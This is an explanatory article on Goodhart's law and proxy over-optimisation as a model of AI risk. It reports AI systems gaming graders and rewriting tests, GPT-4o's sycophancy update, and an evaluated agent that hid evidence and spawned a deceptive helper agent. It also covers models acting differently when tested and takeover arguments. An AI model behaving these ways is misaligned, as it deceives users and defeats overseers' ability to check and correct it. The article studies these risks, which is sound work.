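# Goodhart's law and the over-optimisation of proxy objectives as a model of AI risk

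## What Goodhart's law says and how AI training uses proxies

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. AI researchers now apply it to AI training. Developers can rarely write down what they want from a system, the intended objective, in a form that a computer can score. They instead optimise a proxy objective, or proxy, which is a quantity they can measure, such as a training loss or a learned reward. Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy past the turning point, where the intended objective stops improving or gets worse. Many researchers treat over-optimisation as a basic model of how AI could go badly wrong. Others think that machine learning already has the tools to deal with it, or that the danger comes from something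 else.

### From monetary policy to machine learning

Goodhart's remark grew out of an equation that stopped predicting the demand for money. Around 1970, at the Bank of England, Goodhart estimated how much money people and firms in Britain would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche quotes a Bank colleague who judged such equations accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". The Bank also used Goodhart's results as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending, since a predictable demand for money meant that it could rely on interest rates alone.

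The controls ended in 1971. Over the next two years bank lending and broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the equation predicted. Goodhart's memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) attributes much of this to the change of regime. Banks freed from the old controls competed for deposits by offering much better interest rates, which gave people new reasons to hold money in that form. The equation for a narrower measure of money remained accurate. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator. He turned this observation into what the memoir calls "a jocular footnote" in a paper for a 1975 conference in Australia. In its usual wording, an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". *What is Goodhart's Law?*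 (Steele, 1999) clarifies that the law is about real regularities that depend on the institutions of their time, not flukes in the data.

The best-known version of the law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following a 1996 essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin. Strathern's wording covers any measure that anyone adopts as a goal, including an examination grade, while Goodhart was talking about a relationship between two quantities that a central bank wanted to exploit.

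Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is similar to both. The more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more likely its use is to damage the activity it was meant to track. One of Campbell's examples was a school experiment in Texarkana, where teaching contractors who were paid according to their pupils' gains on a test taught the answers to it. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says that Campbell noticed the problem first and that Goodhart noticed it independently.

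Campbell's law therefore concerns people who game an indicator because something depends on it. The effect in Goodhart's footnote can occur without cheating. British depositors in 1972 were only responding to better interest rates. AI researchers tend to quote Strathern's sentence, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a definition closer to Goodhart's, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse.

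### The proxies in one model's training

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies language models that start from OpenAI's GPT-3. Such a model is first trained on a huge body of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word), and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually follows. The loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability, and it is the first proxy. The developers want helpful and accurate answers, but the loss measures only how well the model predicts text, including any errors in it.

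Developers then train the model further on answers that people wrote as demonstrations. The loss has the same form as before, so the proxy is now how closely the model's answers resemble the demonstrations.

People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, so in the next stage labellers see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which learns from human or AI judgements to score outputs and then serves as a proxy. In the standard set-up, the probability that answer A beats answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))), which depends only on the difference between their scores. The reward model is itself trained on a proxy, which is how well it predicts the labellers' choices. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture on training with human feedback, Lambert calls reward-model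 accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the language model is called the policy. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a system uses to choose its outputs or actions. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model's score is the proxy. Some developers replace the human labellers with an AI judge, which is cheaper, but training then also rewards answers whose flaws the judge misses.

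For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a reward model. An automatic checker compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the program against a set of tests, and the proxy is whether the output passes. This check is narrow, although it looks more objective than a learned score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct guess with an invented derivation earns the same reward as sound reasoning. Scoring well on a reward through behaviour its designers did not want is called reward hacking.

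### Two gaps between a good score and a good model

A model can do better on its training examples than on new ones. The difference is called the generalisation gap. A model with a large gap has overfitted, which means it has memorised details of its examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. Developers can measure the gap by holding some data back from training and comparing the model's scores on the two sets. Lambert stresses that both scores measure the same task on different data.

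The other gap is between the objective the developers wrote and the one they meant. For a single output, the misspecification error is the difference between the proxy's score and the output's true value. Testing on held-out data does little to expose this error, because the same flawed proxy scores that data too. In Lambert's account of over-optimisation, the model's proxy score improves even on held-out data, while users' satisfaction diverges from that score.

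On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model validate nearly anything a user said, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's account, training had included a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards. The update did well on standard benchmarks, and users in trial comparisons preferred it. Expert testers remarked that the model "felt off", but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user. Collecting more ratings would probably not have helped, because users were rewarding the behaviour that OpenAI later regretted.

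In practice the two gaps interact. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons (90,000 in the main experiments of Gao and colleagues), so it has a generalisation gap of its own. Its mistakes on unfamiliar answers become misspecification error for the policy that trains against it. More comparisons reduce this part of the error.

They do not reduce the mismatch between what labellers mark as better and what people really want. The standard example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look, from the camera's angle, as if it had grasped a ball. Gao and colleagues deliberately leave that mismatch out of their experiments. A large reward model stands in for the human labellers, and its "gold" score counts as the truth, so the experiments measure only how far a smaller reward model, trained on the large model's labels, departs from it. The same paper suggests that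 overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. The dispute over known remedies depends largely on how far that comparison holds.

### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

Misspecification error can do harm by several routes, and they call for different responses. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four, which often occur together.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus a random error. An output with a very high score is then likely to be good, but also likely to have had a lucky error, so anyone who picks the top scorers is picking partly for luck. A reward model with noisy scores has this effect: the best-scoring of a hundred answers is usually a good answer, though not as good as its score. Gao and colleagues work out the size of the shortfall when value and error are independent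 and normally distributed:

expected gain in true value = gain in proxy × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

If true value and noise have equal variances, an answer that scores two points above average is expected to be worth one point more than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is fairly benign in this form, because true value still rises with the proxy, only more slowly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the easiest of the four kinds of Goodhart effect to beat, since a Bayesian can discount high scores. Such well-behaved noise cannot make true value fall as the proxy rises. When Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward rose and then fell, they concluded that some other mechanism, or less well-behaved noise, must be responsible.

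*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, if longer answers are better throughout a reward model's training data, the model may score longer answers higher without limit, even though extra length stops helping at some point beyond the lengths in that data. Gao and colleagues report seeing this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The proxy may be too simple, like a straight line through data that curve outside the observed range. Or the underlying rule may change outside that range, as when wind speeds follow one rule near the ground and another above a certain height. More data from the ordinary range can help with the first problem but not the second. *Embedded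 Agency* rates extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change can be sharp.

In *causal Goodhart*, acting on the proxy, or on something connected with it, breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who drills pupils in test-taking, which makes scores on one test a worse predictor of how the pupils would do on another. For language models, Gao and colleagues again use answer length as the example. Longer answers may tend to be better only because informative answers need more words. If a reward model has learned this correlation, it rewards length itself, and training produces answers that are padded but no more informative. This padding would be useless even at moderate lengths, whereas in the extremal example extra length does help up to a point.

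*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another agent whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The AI counterpart is a coding agent that earns reward when a program passes its tests, and so rewrites the tests. In 2022 Gao and colleagues treated adversarial behaviour as a future possibility because the models in their experiments were too weak for it, and warned that their measured trends might break down once models became capable of it. By 2026 Wang and colleagues could list test rewriting and reward tampering among the established patterns of reward hacking in agents, and Lambert describes current models that exploit graders and test harnesses without solving the task.

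### Measuring and limiting optimisation

To find out when a proxy fails, researchers need a measure of how much optimisation has taken place. They usually compare the optimised policy with the reference policy, which is the model as it was before optimisation, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π(y) for the probability that the optimised policy produces output y, and π₀(y) for the probability under the reference policy. Then

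KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

with the sum running over all possible outputs. The result is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the optimised policy comes to favour outputs that the reference policy would seldom produce. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case. If someone samples from the reference policy until an output falls in some chosen set, and the reference policy lands in that set with probability p, the divergence is −log p. For a one-in-a-thousand set it comes to about 6.9 nats.

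The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n: draw n outputs from the reference policy and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. No retraining takes place, and the KL divergence follows from n alone, as long as no two outputs tie:

KL(best-of-n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the fraction of the reference policy's outputs that score below a given output. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Under that density, the average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

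For n = 1,000 the divergence is about 5.9 nats, one nat less than for a strict one-in-a-thousand selection, because the best of a thousand draws is not always in the top thousandth. For n = 4 it is only 0.6 nats. Best-of-n suits small amounts of optimisation because the number of samples needed rises exponentially with the divergence. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples for each answer. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to optimise further.

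KL divergence is only a rough measure of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in reward, so values from the two methods are not directly comparable. A policy can also drift in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the true value, and a very small, well-targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour.

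Developers have two standard ways to hold optimisation back. Early stopping means ending optimisation before the proxy reaches its maximum, ideally near the turning point. Regularisation means adding any penalty or constraint that discourages extreme solutions. In training with human feedback the usual choice is a KL penalty, so that the policy maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where a larger β keeps it closer to the reference policy. The hope, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes it, is that balancing the reward against the penalty gives good results even though the reward contains errors.

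Researchers who accept these definitions still disagree about what they imply for AI risk. Some hold that any fixed proxy fails under strong enough optimisation, so training ever more capable systems on one is inherently dangerous. Others see over-optimisation as a kind of overfitting, which practitioners have long limited with early stopping, regularisation and better data. A third group thinks Goodhart's law is the wrong model, because the danger of an AI system does not depend mainly on how hard its developers optimised an imperfect score.

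## King Midas, the monkey's paw and the case that strong optimisation breaks any proxy

People who think that any fixed proxy fails under strong enough optimisation often illustrate this with one of two stories about wishes. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the god Bacchus offers King Midas any gift he likes, and Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold. He is delighted when the power works on a twig and a stone, but when he sits down to eat, the bread hardens in his hand.

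In W. W. Jacobs's short story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a dried paw grants three wishes to each of three owners. One owner, a father, wishes for £200. Soon afterwards a man from his son's factory tells him that the machinery has killed his son, and the company pays the father £200. He then wishes for his son's return, and something knocks at the door. He uses his third wish to send it away.

### From magic to machines

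Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), applied such stories to computers. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) retells "The Monkey's Paw" as one of many tales in which magic takes people literally. In one of Wiener's own, more practical examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine that learned strategy from war games might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. Wiener was mainly worried about machines that act too fast for people to intervene. Before starting such a machine, he wrote, people need to check that its goal is "the purpose which we really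 desire".

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, has often used the story of Midas, which does not appear in Wiener's article, to make the same point. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) also puts it in mathematical terms. If a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) adds that this does not require machine consciousness, only a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly.

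In his 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described a machine that brings about any outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is in a burning building, and he asks for her to be far from its centre. The building explodes and throws her body a long way. He could add that she must be alive, and then that she must be unhurt, but the wish would still leave something out. Yudkowsky concluded that a wish is safe only if the granter shares all of the wisher's standards for judging outcomes.

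In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", meaning that an AI satisfies its stated goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who stated it. In one of his examples, an AI whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins.

### The argument in steps

Without the magic, the argument goes like this:

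1. What people want has many parts.
2. Any proxy leaves some of those parts out.
3. The parts compete for limited resources, such as money, time or attention.
4. A strong optimiser moves resources from the omitted parts to the measured ones for as long as this raises the proxy at all.
5. Each further gain in the measured parts is worth less, and each further loss in the omitted parts costs more. Past some point, total value falls.

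Economists have studied gaps in human contracts. An employer cannot write a contract that covers every circumstance, so the parties fill the gaps later by renegotiating or going to court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that a perfect reward is usually impossible for similar reasons. They advise researchers to design systems on the assumption that the reward will always differ from what people want, instead of treating each mismatch as a mistake to correct.

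The third step does not always hold. A model that learns to reason better may become both more accurate and more useful, in which case optimising for one also improves the other. The argument applies once these shared improvements run out and the only way to raise the proxy further is to sacrifice some of what it leaves out.

Suppose, for example, that a budget of 100 can be spent on two things people care about, with a going to the first and b to the second. True value is √a + √b, so each extra unit of spending on either one adds less than the unit before. The proxy includes only √a.

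| Spent on a | Spent on b | Proxy (√a) | True value (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

If the optimiser starts with only 10 units on a, true value rises with the proxy until the split is even. Moving the remaining units to a then raises the proxy from 7.1 to 10 but lowers true value from 14.1 to 10. Most of this damage comes late. The first 25 units moved past the even split lower true value by about 0.5, while the last unit alone lowers it by about 0.95 and raises the proxy by only 0.05. Someone who could see only the proxy would see it rise throughout and couldn't tell when true value began to fall.

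### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this reasoning into a theorem about a person who gives a robot an incomplete objective. The model makes these assumptions:

- The state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the person's utility rises with each of them.
- A constraint limits which states are possible. Raising any attribute uses up some of the room the constraint allows, so at the limit one attribute can rise only if another falls.
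- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot go.
- The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes, and it rises with each attribute it includes.
- The robot changes the world gradually, moving only through possible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go. If the proxy has no maximum, the robot raises it without limit.

The model does not specify how the robot optimises, so the results hold for any method.

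The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed room to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final. In the square-root example, b is zero in the final state.

Such a state might still be acceptable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation drives utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. First, for every level of utility, the set of possible states that are at least that good must be compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, an omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum value. If compactness fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct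 an incomplete proxy that the robot could optimise fully while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. If every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, the set is compact under some further technical assumptions.

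The square-root example does not meet the second condition. Spending on b cannot go below zero, so true value never falls below 10. If true value were log a + log b instead, it would fall without limit as b approached zero. The logarithm better describes something people cannot do without, such as food, while the square root better describes something they would miss but could do without. How bad the outcome gets therefore depends on what the proxy leaves out and how far that can fall. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy have a separate theorem on whether the outcome amounts to a catastrophe.

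Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimises this proxy, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting level. The same eventually happens with every other pair of attributes.

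The theorem describes what happens when optimisation goes on indefinitely. It does not establish how far away the turning point is or whether any real training run would reach it. It also assumes that the person never changes the proxy, and the same paper shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

One remedy in the paper is for the robot to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. A suitable proxy then matches true utility in every state the robot can reach, so any increase in the proxy also increases true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard to achieve, because there are probably many omitted attributes and the designers do not know them all.

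The other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. On its own, this guarantees very little. The robot might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The guarantee improves if the robot wastes nothing and lowers omitted attributes only to raise measured ones. The person can then build a proxy from the attributes that matter most at the moment, let the robot run briefly and choose again. Each round improves true utility, as long as the robot changes the world slowly relative to the person's reaction time and doesn't interfere with the revisions. If both remedies are combined under stronger assumptions, the process converges on the best possible state.

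The result is therefore a much stronger case against optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy to the end than against optimisation in general. Russell would drop fixed objectives altogether. In the "assistance games" he proposes, a machine aims to satisfy a person's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what the person does. Under certain assumptions, such a machine has no incentive to stop people from switching it off, since their wish to do so is evidence about what they want. Russell acknowledges that people often act against their own preferences, and that a machine might gradually change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Human behaviour is thus an imperfect proxy too, although a machine can allow for this if its model of people includes the imperfection.

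### Take Goodhart Seriously

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, extend the argument to general-purpose AI and conclude that developers need a limit on optimisation. They begin with an assumption they consider common in machine learning, namely that a trained model actually satisfies the objective it was trained on. They argue that it never quite does, because the trained model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by the sum of three errors:

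excess loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

The approximation error exists because no finite network can represent every possible function. The estimation error comes from training on a limited sample of data, and the optimisation error comes from stopping the search before it finds the best parameters. None of these errors can be negative, and in practice all three are above zero. A trained model would therefore fall short of its written objective even if that objective were perfect. Any mismatch between the written objective and the intended one adds to these errors.

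Maier and colleagues rely on mathematical results by El-Mhamdi and co-authors, which suggest that the effect of strong optimisation depends on how common extreme values of the total gap are compared with extreme values of the true goal. If extreme gaps are more common, the highest-scoring models will increasingly be those with large errors in their favour, and true value can fall as the proxy rises. Developers cannot check which case they are in, because they have no formula for the true goal. Maier and colleagues think the bad case is a "plausible default", since the gap can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained.

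Maier and colleagues then connect this to loss of control through *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some subgoals, such as continuing to run, acquiring resources and avoiding changes to one's goals, are useful for almost any final goal. Strong optimisation of an autonomous system would therefore favour resistance to human control. Since nobody can locate the turning point in advance, they want a "principled limit" on optimisation. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's size to cap how far it can be optimised.

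The early steps of this argument are uncontroversial, but the step to a "plausible default" is weaker. The mathematical results cover only particular families of probability distributions, and not knowing how often extreme errors occur is not evidence that they are common. The number of unconstrained directions is a reason for concern, but it does not show how large the errors are in the outputs that training actually reaches.

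The proposed limit is difficult to set because a safety margin has to be measured from the point where danger begins, and Maier and colleagues hold that nobody can know where that is. They also list early stopping as a source of optimisation error and then recommend it as a remedy. This is consistent, because falling short of a flawed objective can be good, but it means some of the errors in their formula may make a system safer.

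### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, also supports the claim that training on proxies could end in disaster. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 and in November gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening statement that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would make the decisions that humans make now, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast as they can.

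In an interview the following week, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Patel asked about the risk of a takeover within 6 to 12 months. Christiano said it looked more like 10% than 1% over the next year. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a figure of "maybe 20 percent" for the same period, but that covers a wider range of outcomes, including collateral damage. Wilkins objects that Christiano's place on OpenAI's board undermines his message, but this criticises his conduct and does not address his argument.

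According to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), Christiano and Hinton warned that training gives AI an incentive to score well on a task instead of teaching it to help people, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading. They described training on human feedback as a temporary fix. Christiano had made a similar point in a September statement, covered by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026). He wrote that reinforcement learning teaches models to obtain as much reward as possible, which could lead them to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they had done. He thought that recent incidents had made the danger more than theoretical.

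His example in Toronto was a Claude agent in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Field, the agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge, and a human maintainer was blocking it. The agent hid evidence of its actions and created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. The incident fits the fourth step of the argument, since the agent sacrificed honesty, which the task did not measure, to complete it. But this is a single case, and far less serious than a takeover.

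Christiano's forecast also depends on premises that have little to do with Goodhart's law. He expects AI to speed up AI research, doubts that laboratories can protect their models from theft, and fears that competition will keep developers from slowing down. His probabilities are personal judgements, not results of a theorem. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the harm comes from moving resources away from whatever the proxy omits, whereas Christiano is concerned that an AI model may acquire a goal connected with reward and act against people who could interfere with it.

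According to Patel's summary of the interview, he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano wants developers to slow down immediately and stop training bigger models until they have the means to slow down later. Christiano's proposal concerns which systems developers should train, whereas Maier and colleagues would limit how far developers optimise a system.

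### How far the analogies hold

Unlike Midas, developers get more than one wish. They train a model, test it and change the reward before training the next one. They can also withdraw a model that goes wrong, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update after three days. Retellings often make Midas's mistake permanent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, for example, have him starve to death, but in Ovid's version Bacchus takes pity on him and lets him wash the power away in a river. A mistake is much less dangerous when people can notice and undo it in time, which is why Wiener limited his warning to machines that people cannot stop soon enough.

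Ovid's version also shows how a test can mislead. Midas tried out his power on things he did not need to eat, and the tests went well. A developer who tests a model only on ordinary tasks could make the same mistake. Repeated trials are also less reassuring if a capable model behaves differently during them. In Gibbs's account, Christiano warned that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

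"The Monkey's Paw" illustrates the trade-off well, because the father gets his £200 by losing something he never thought to mention. But Jacobs's story is misleading about the motive, because the wishes are meant to go wrong. A holy man put a spell on the paw to show that people who interfere with fate will regret it. An optimiser gives no weight to whatever the proxy omits, so it has no reason to harm an omitted part unless doing so raises the proxy. Some omitted parts may be unharmed or even improve.

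Both stories also depend on a granter that takes words literally, and current language models are very unlike that. The Future of Life Institute illustrated the Midas problem with a household robot that is asked for a high-protein dinner and cooks the family cat, because it does not understand that the cat has sentimental value. A current model can easily predict that the family would be horrified, and models in general infer a great deal that their users leave unsaid. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. If the danger were that machines misunderstand requests, it would have shrunk as the machines improved.

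The usual reply is that the wish in the analogy corresponds to the reward developers use in training, not to a user's request. The training algorithm applies that reward literally, making high-scoring behaviour more likely whatever the model understands about the designers' intentions. A coding agent may understand that its user wants a working program, but if rewriting the tests earns the same reward with less effort, training can reinforce that instead. Bostrom similarly argued in 2014 that an AI might understand what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. Better understanding could even make the problem worse, because a model that can work out what its users want can also work out what its grader will accept. There is now evidence that some models do seek reward in this way.

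This reply has limits too, because training pushes a model away from its designers' intentions only where some other behaviour scores higher, or scores equally well and is easier for the model to find. If honest work earns the highest reward on nearly every task, training mostly reinforces honest work. Developers also can't infer a model's goal from a high score, since a model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is to score well can behave identically on every task where the two goals agree. The strength of the Midas argument therefore depends on how often the reward conflicts with its designers' intentions, and on whether developers find those conflicts before training reinforces behaviour that exploits them.

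## The case that over-optimisation is overfitting with known remedies

Machine-learning practitioners have standard ways to prevent or limit overfitting. If over-optimisation of a reward is the same phenomenon, developers already have many of the tools they need to address it.

"Too much efficiency makes everything worse", a 2022 essay by the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, is a well-known statement of the comparison. He applies the remedies for overfitting to schools, markets and governments as well as to AI. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2022) praised this wider application. Sohl-Dickstein does not claim that the remedies are sufficient, and he ends the essay with his fears about AI.

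### The strong version of Goodhart's law

Sohl-Dickstein starts with an image classifier meant to label the pictures in a standard test set accurately. Training on the test set would be cheating, so he trains it on other pictures. Accuracy is also hard to train for directly, because it changes in jumps and gives the training algorithm no slope to follow, so he uses a smoother loss. The classifier therefore learns from proxy data and a proxy objective.

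At first the proxy and the goal improve together. Once training has exhausted what they have in common, the goal stops improving, which Sohl-Dickstein regards as the usual form of Goodhart's law. If training continues, the goal often gets worse, and can end up much worse than without any optimisation. He calls this the strong version of the law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) make a similar mathematical distinction between a weak law, under which over-optimising is useless, and a strong one, under which it is harmful.

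The strong version of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the proxy eventually makes the goal worse, needs a separate explanation. *Constructing Goodhart*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "surprisingly non-trivial" to build a model in which optimising a nearly correct proxy is worse than not optimising. Sohl-Dickstein argues that the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the top-scoring option to score well partly by luck, explains why the gap between proxy and goal grows but not why the goal declines. He thinks one common cause of the decline is a model whose capacity closely matches the difficulty of the proxy task.

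His six remedies come from machine learning, and he suggests counterparts elsewhere.

| Remedy | In machine learning | One of his examples elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Better proxy | Collect training examples that resemble the situations the model will face | Write laws and incentives that reward what people want |
| Regularisation | Penalise large parameters | Charge a small fee for every email |
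| Noise | Randomly disturb the inputs, parameters or internal state | Give school tests on unannounced dates |
| Early stopping | Watch a separate validation score and stop when it gets worse | Suspend trading when prices become too volatile |
| Less capacity | Use a model too small to overfit | Cap the size or training compute of any AI system |
| More capacity | Use a model large enough to fit the proxy without losing performance on the goal | Invest in basic research on clean energy |

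Sohl-Dickstein considers early stopping the most effective tool against catastrophic overfitting. Regularisation is attractive because it does not have to target the unwanted behaviour. Almost any penalty on unusual models works well, so a developer does not need to know in advance what will go wrong.

### Fitting ten points with 4, 10 and 10,000 parameters

The advice to use either less capacity or more comes from an experiment in which three models fit a curve to the same ten points. Each model is a weighted sum of fixed, random functions of x, and training sets only the weights. With 4 parameters, the model cannot pass through every point, so it fits a smooth curve near them. With 10, the curve passes through every point but swings wildly elsewhere. With 10,000, it also passes through every point but is smooth between them.

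Fitting ten points exactly means solving ten equations. With four weights, there is generally no solution. With ten, there is usually exactly one, and an exact fit has to use it, however extreme it is. With ten thousand, there are infinitely many, and for models of this kind standard training tends to find one with small weights.

In a smaller case that is easy to work out by hand, suppose the true value is always 1 and the training data are two measurements, a correct one of 1 and a slightly wrong one of 1.1. Each point has three features. Their values are 1, 1 and 0 at the first point; 1, 1.01 and 1 at the second; and 1, 2 and 0 at a new point where the model has to make a prediction. The prediction is a weighted sum of whichever features the model has. If several sets of weights fit equally well, training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

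| Features available | Weights | Fit to the two measurements | Prediction at the new point (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1.05 | Off by 0.05 on each | 1.05 |
| First two | −9 and 10 | Exact | 11 |
| All three | 0.50, 0.50 and 0.095 | Exact | 1.5 |

The model with two features has to fit a measurement error of 0.1 using a feature that differs by only 0.01 between the two points. This takes very large weights, and the error at the new point is a hundred times the measurement error. The third feature differs clearly between the two points, so it can absorb most of the measurement error with a small weight. With it, the prediction is still off by 0.5, because the data do not show which of the first two features matters.

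In *double descent*, a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where the model can first fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the peak to extreme sensitivity to noise in a model that has just enough freedom to fit the sample. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) interprets the second fall as a phase in which the network discards irrelevant details. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces the effect in a linear model, without a neural network, and traces it back some three decades before the 2019 paper that made it widely known. Exact results exist for simple models, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that a complete theory is still missing.

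Double descent can also occur during training. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes a hypothesis about *effective model complexity*, roughly the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Longer training can increase this number. Under the hypothesis, increasing it should reduce the error on new data when it is far below or far above the number of training examples, but may help or hurt when the two are close. A developer who stops at the first rise in validation error may therefore miss a later, lower minimum.

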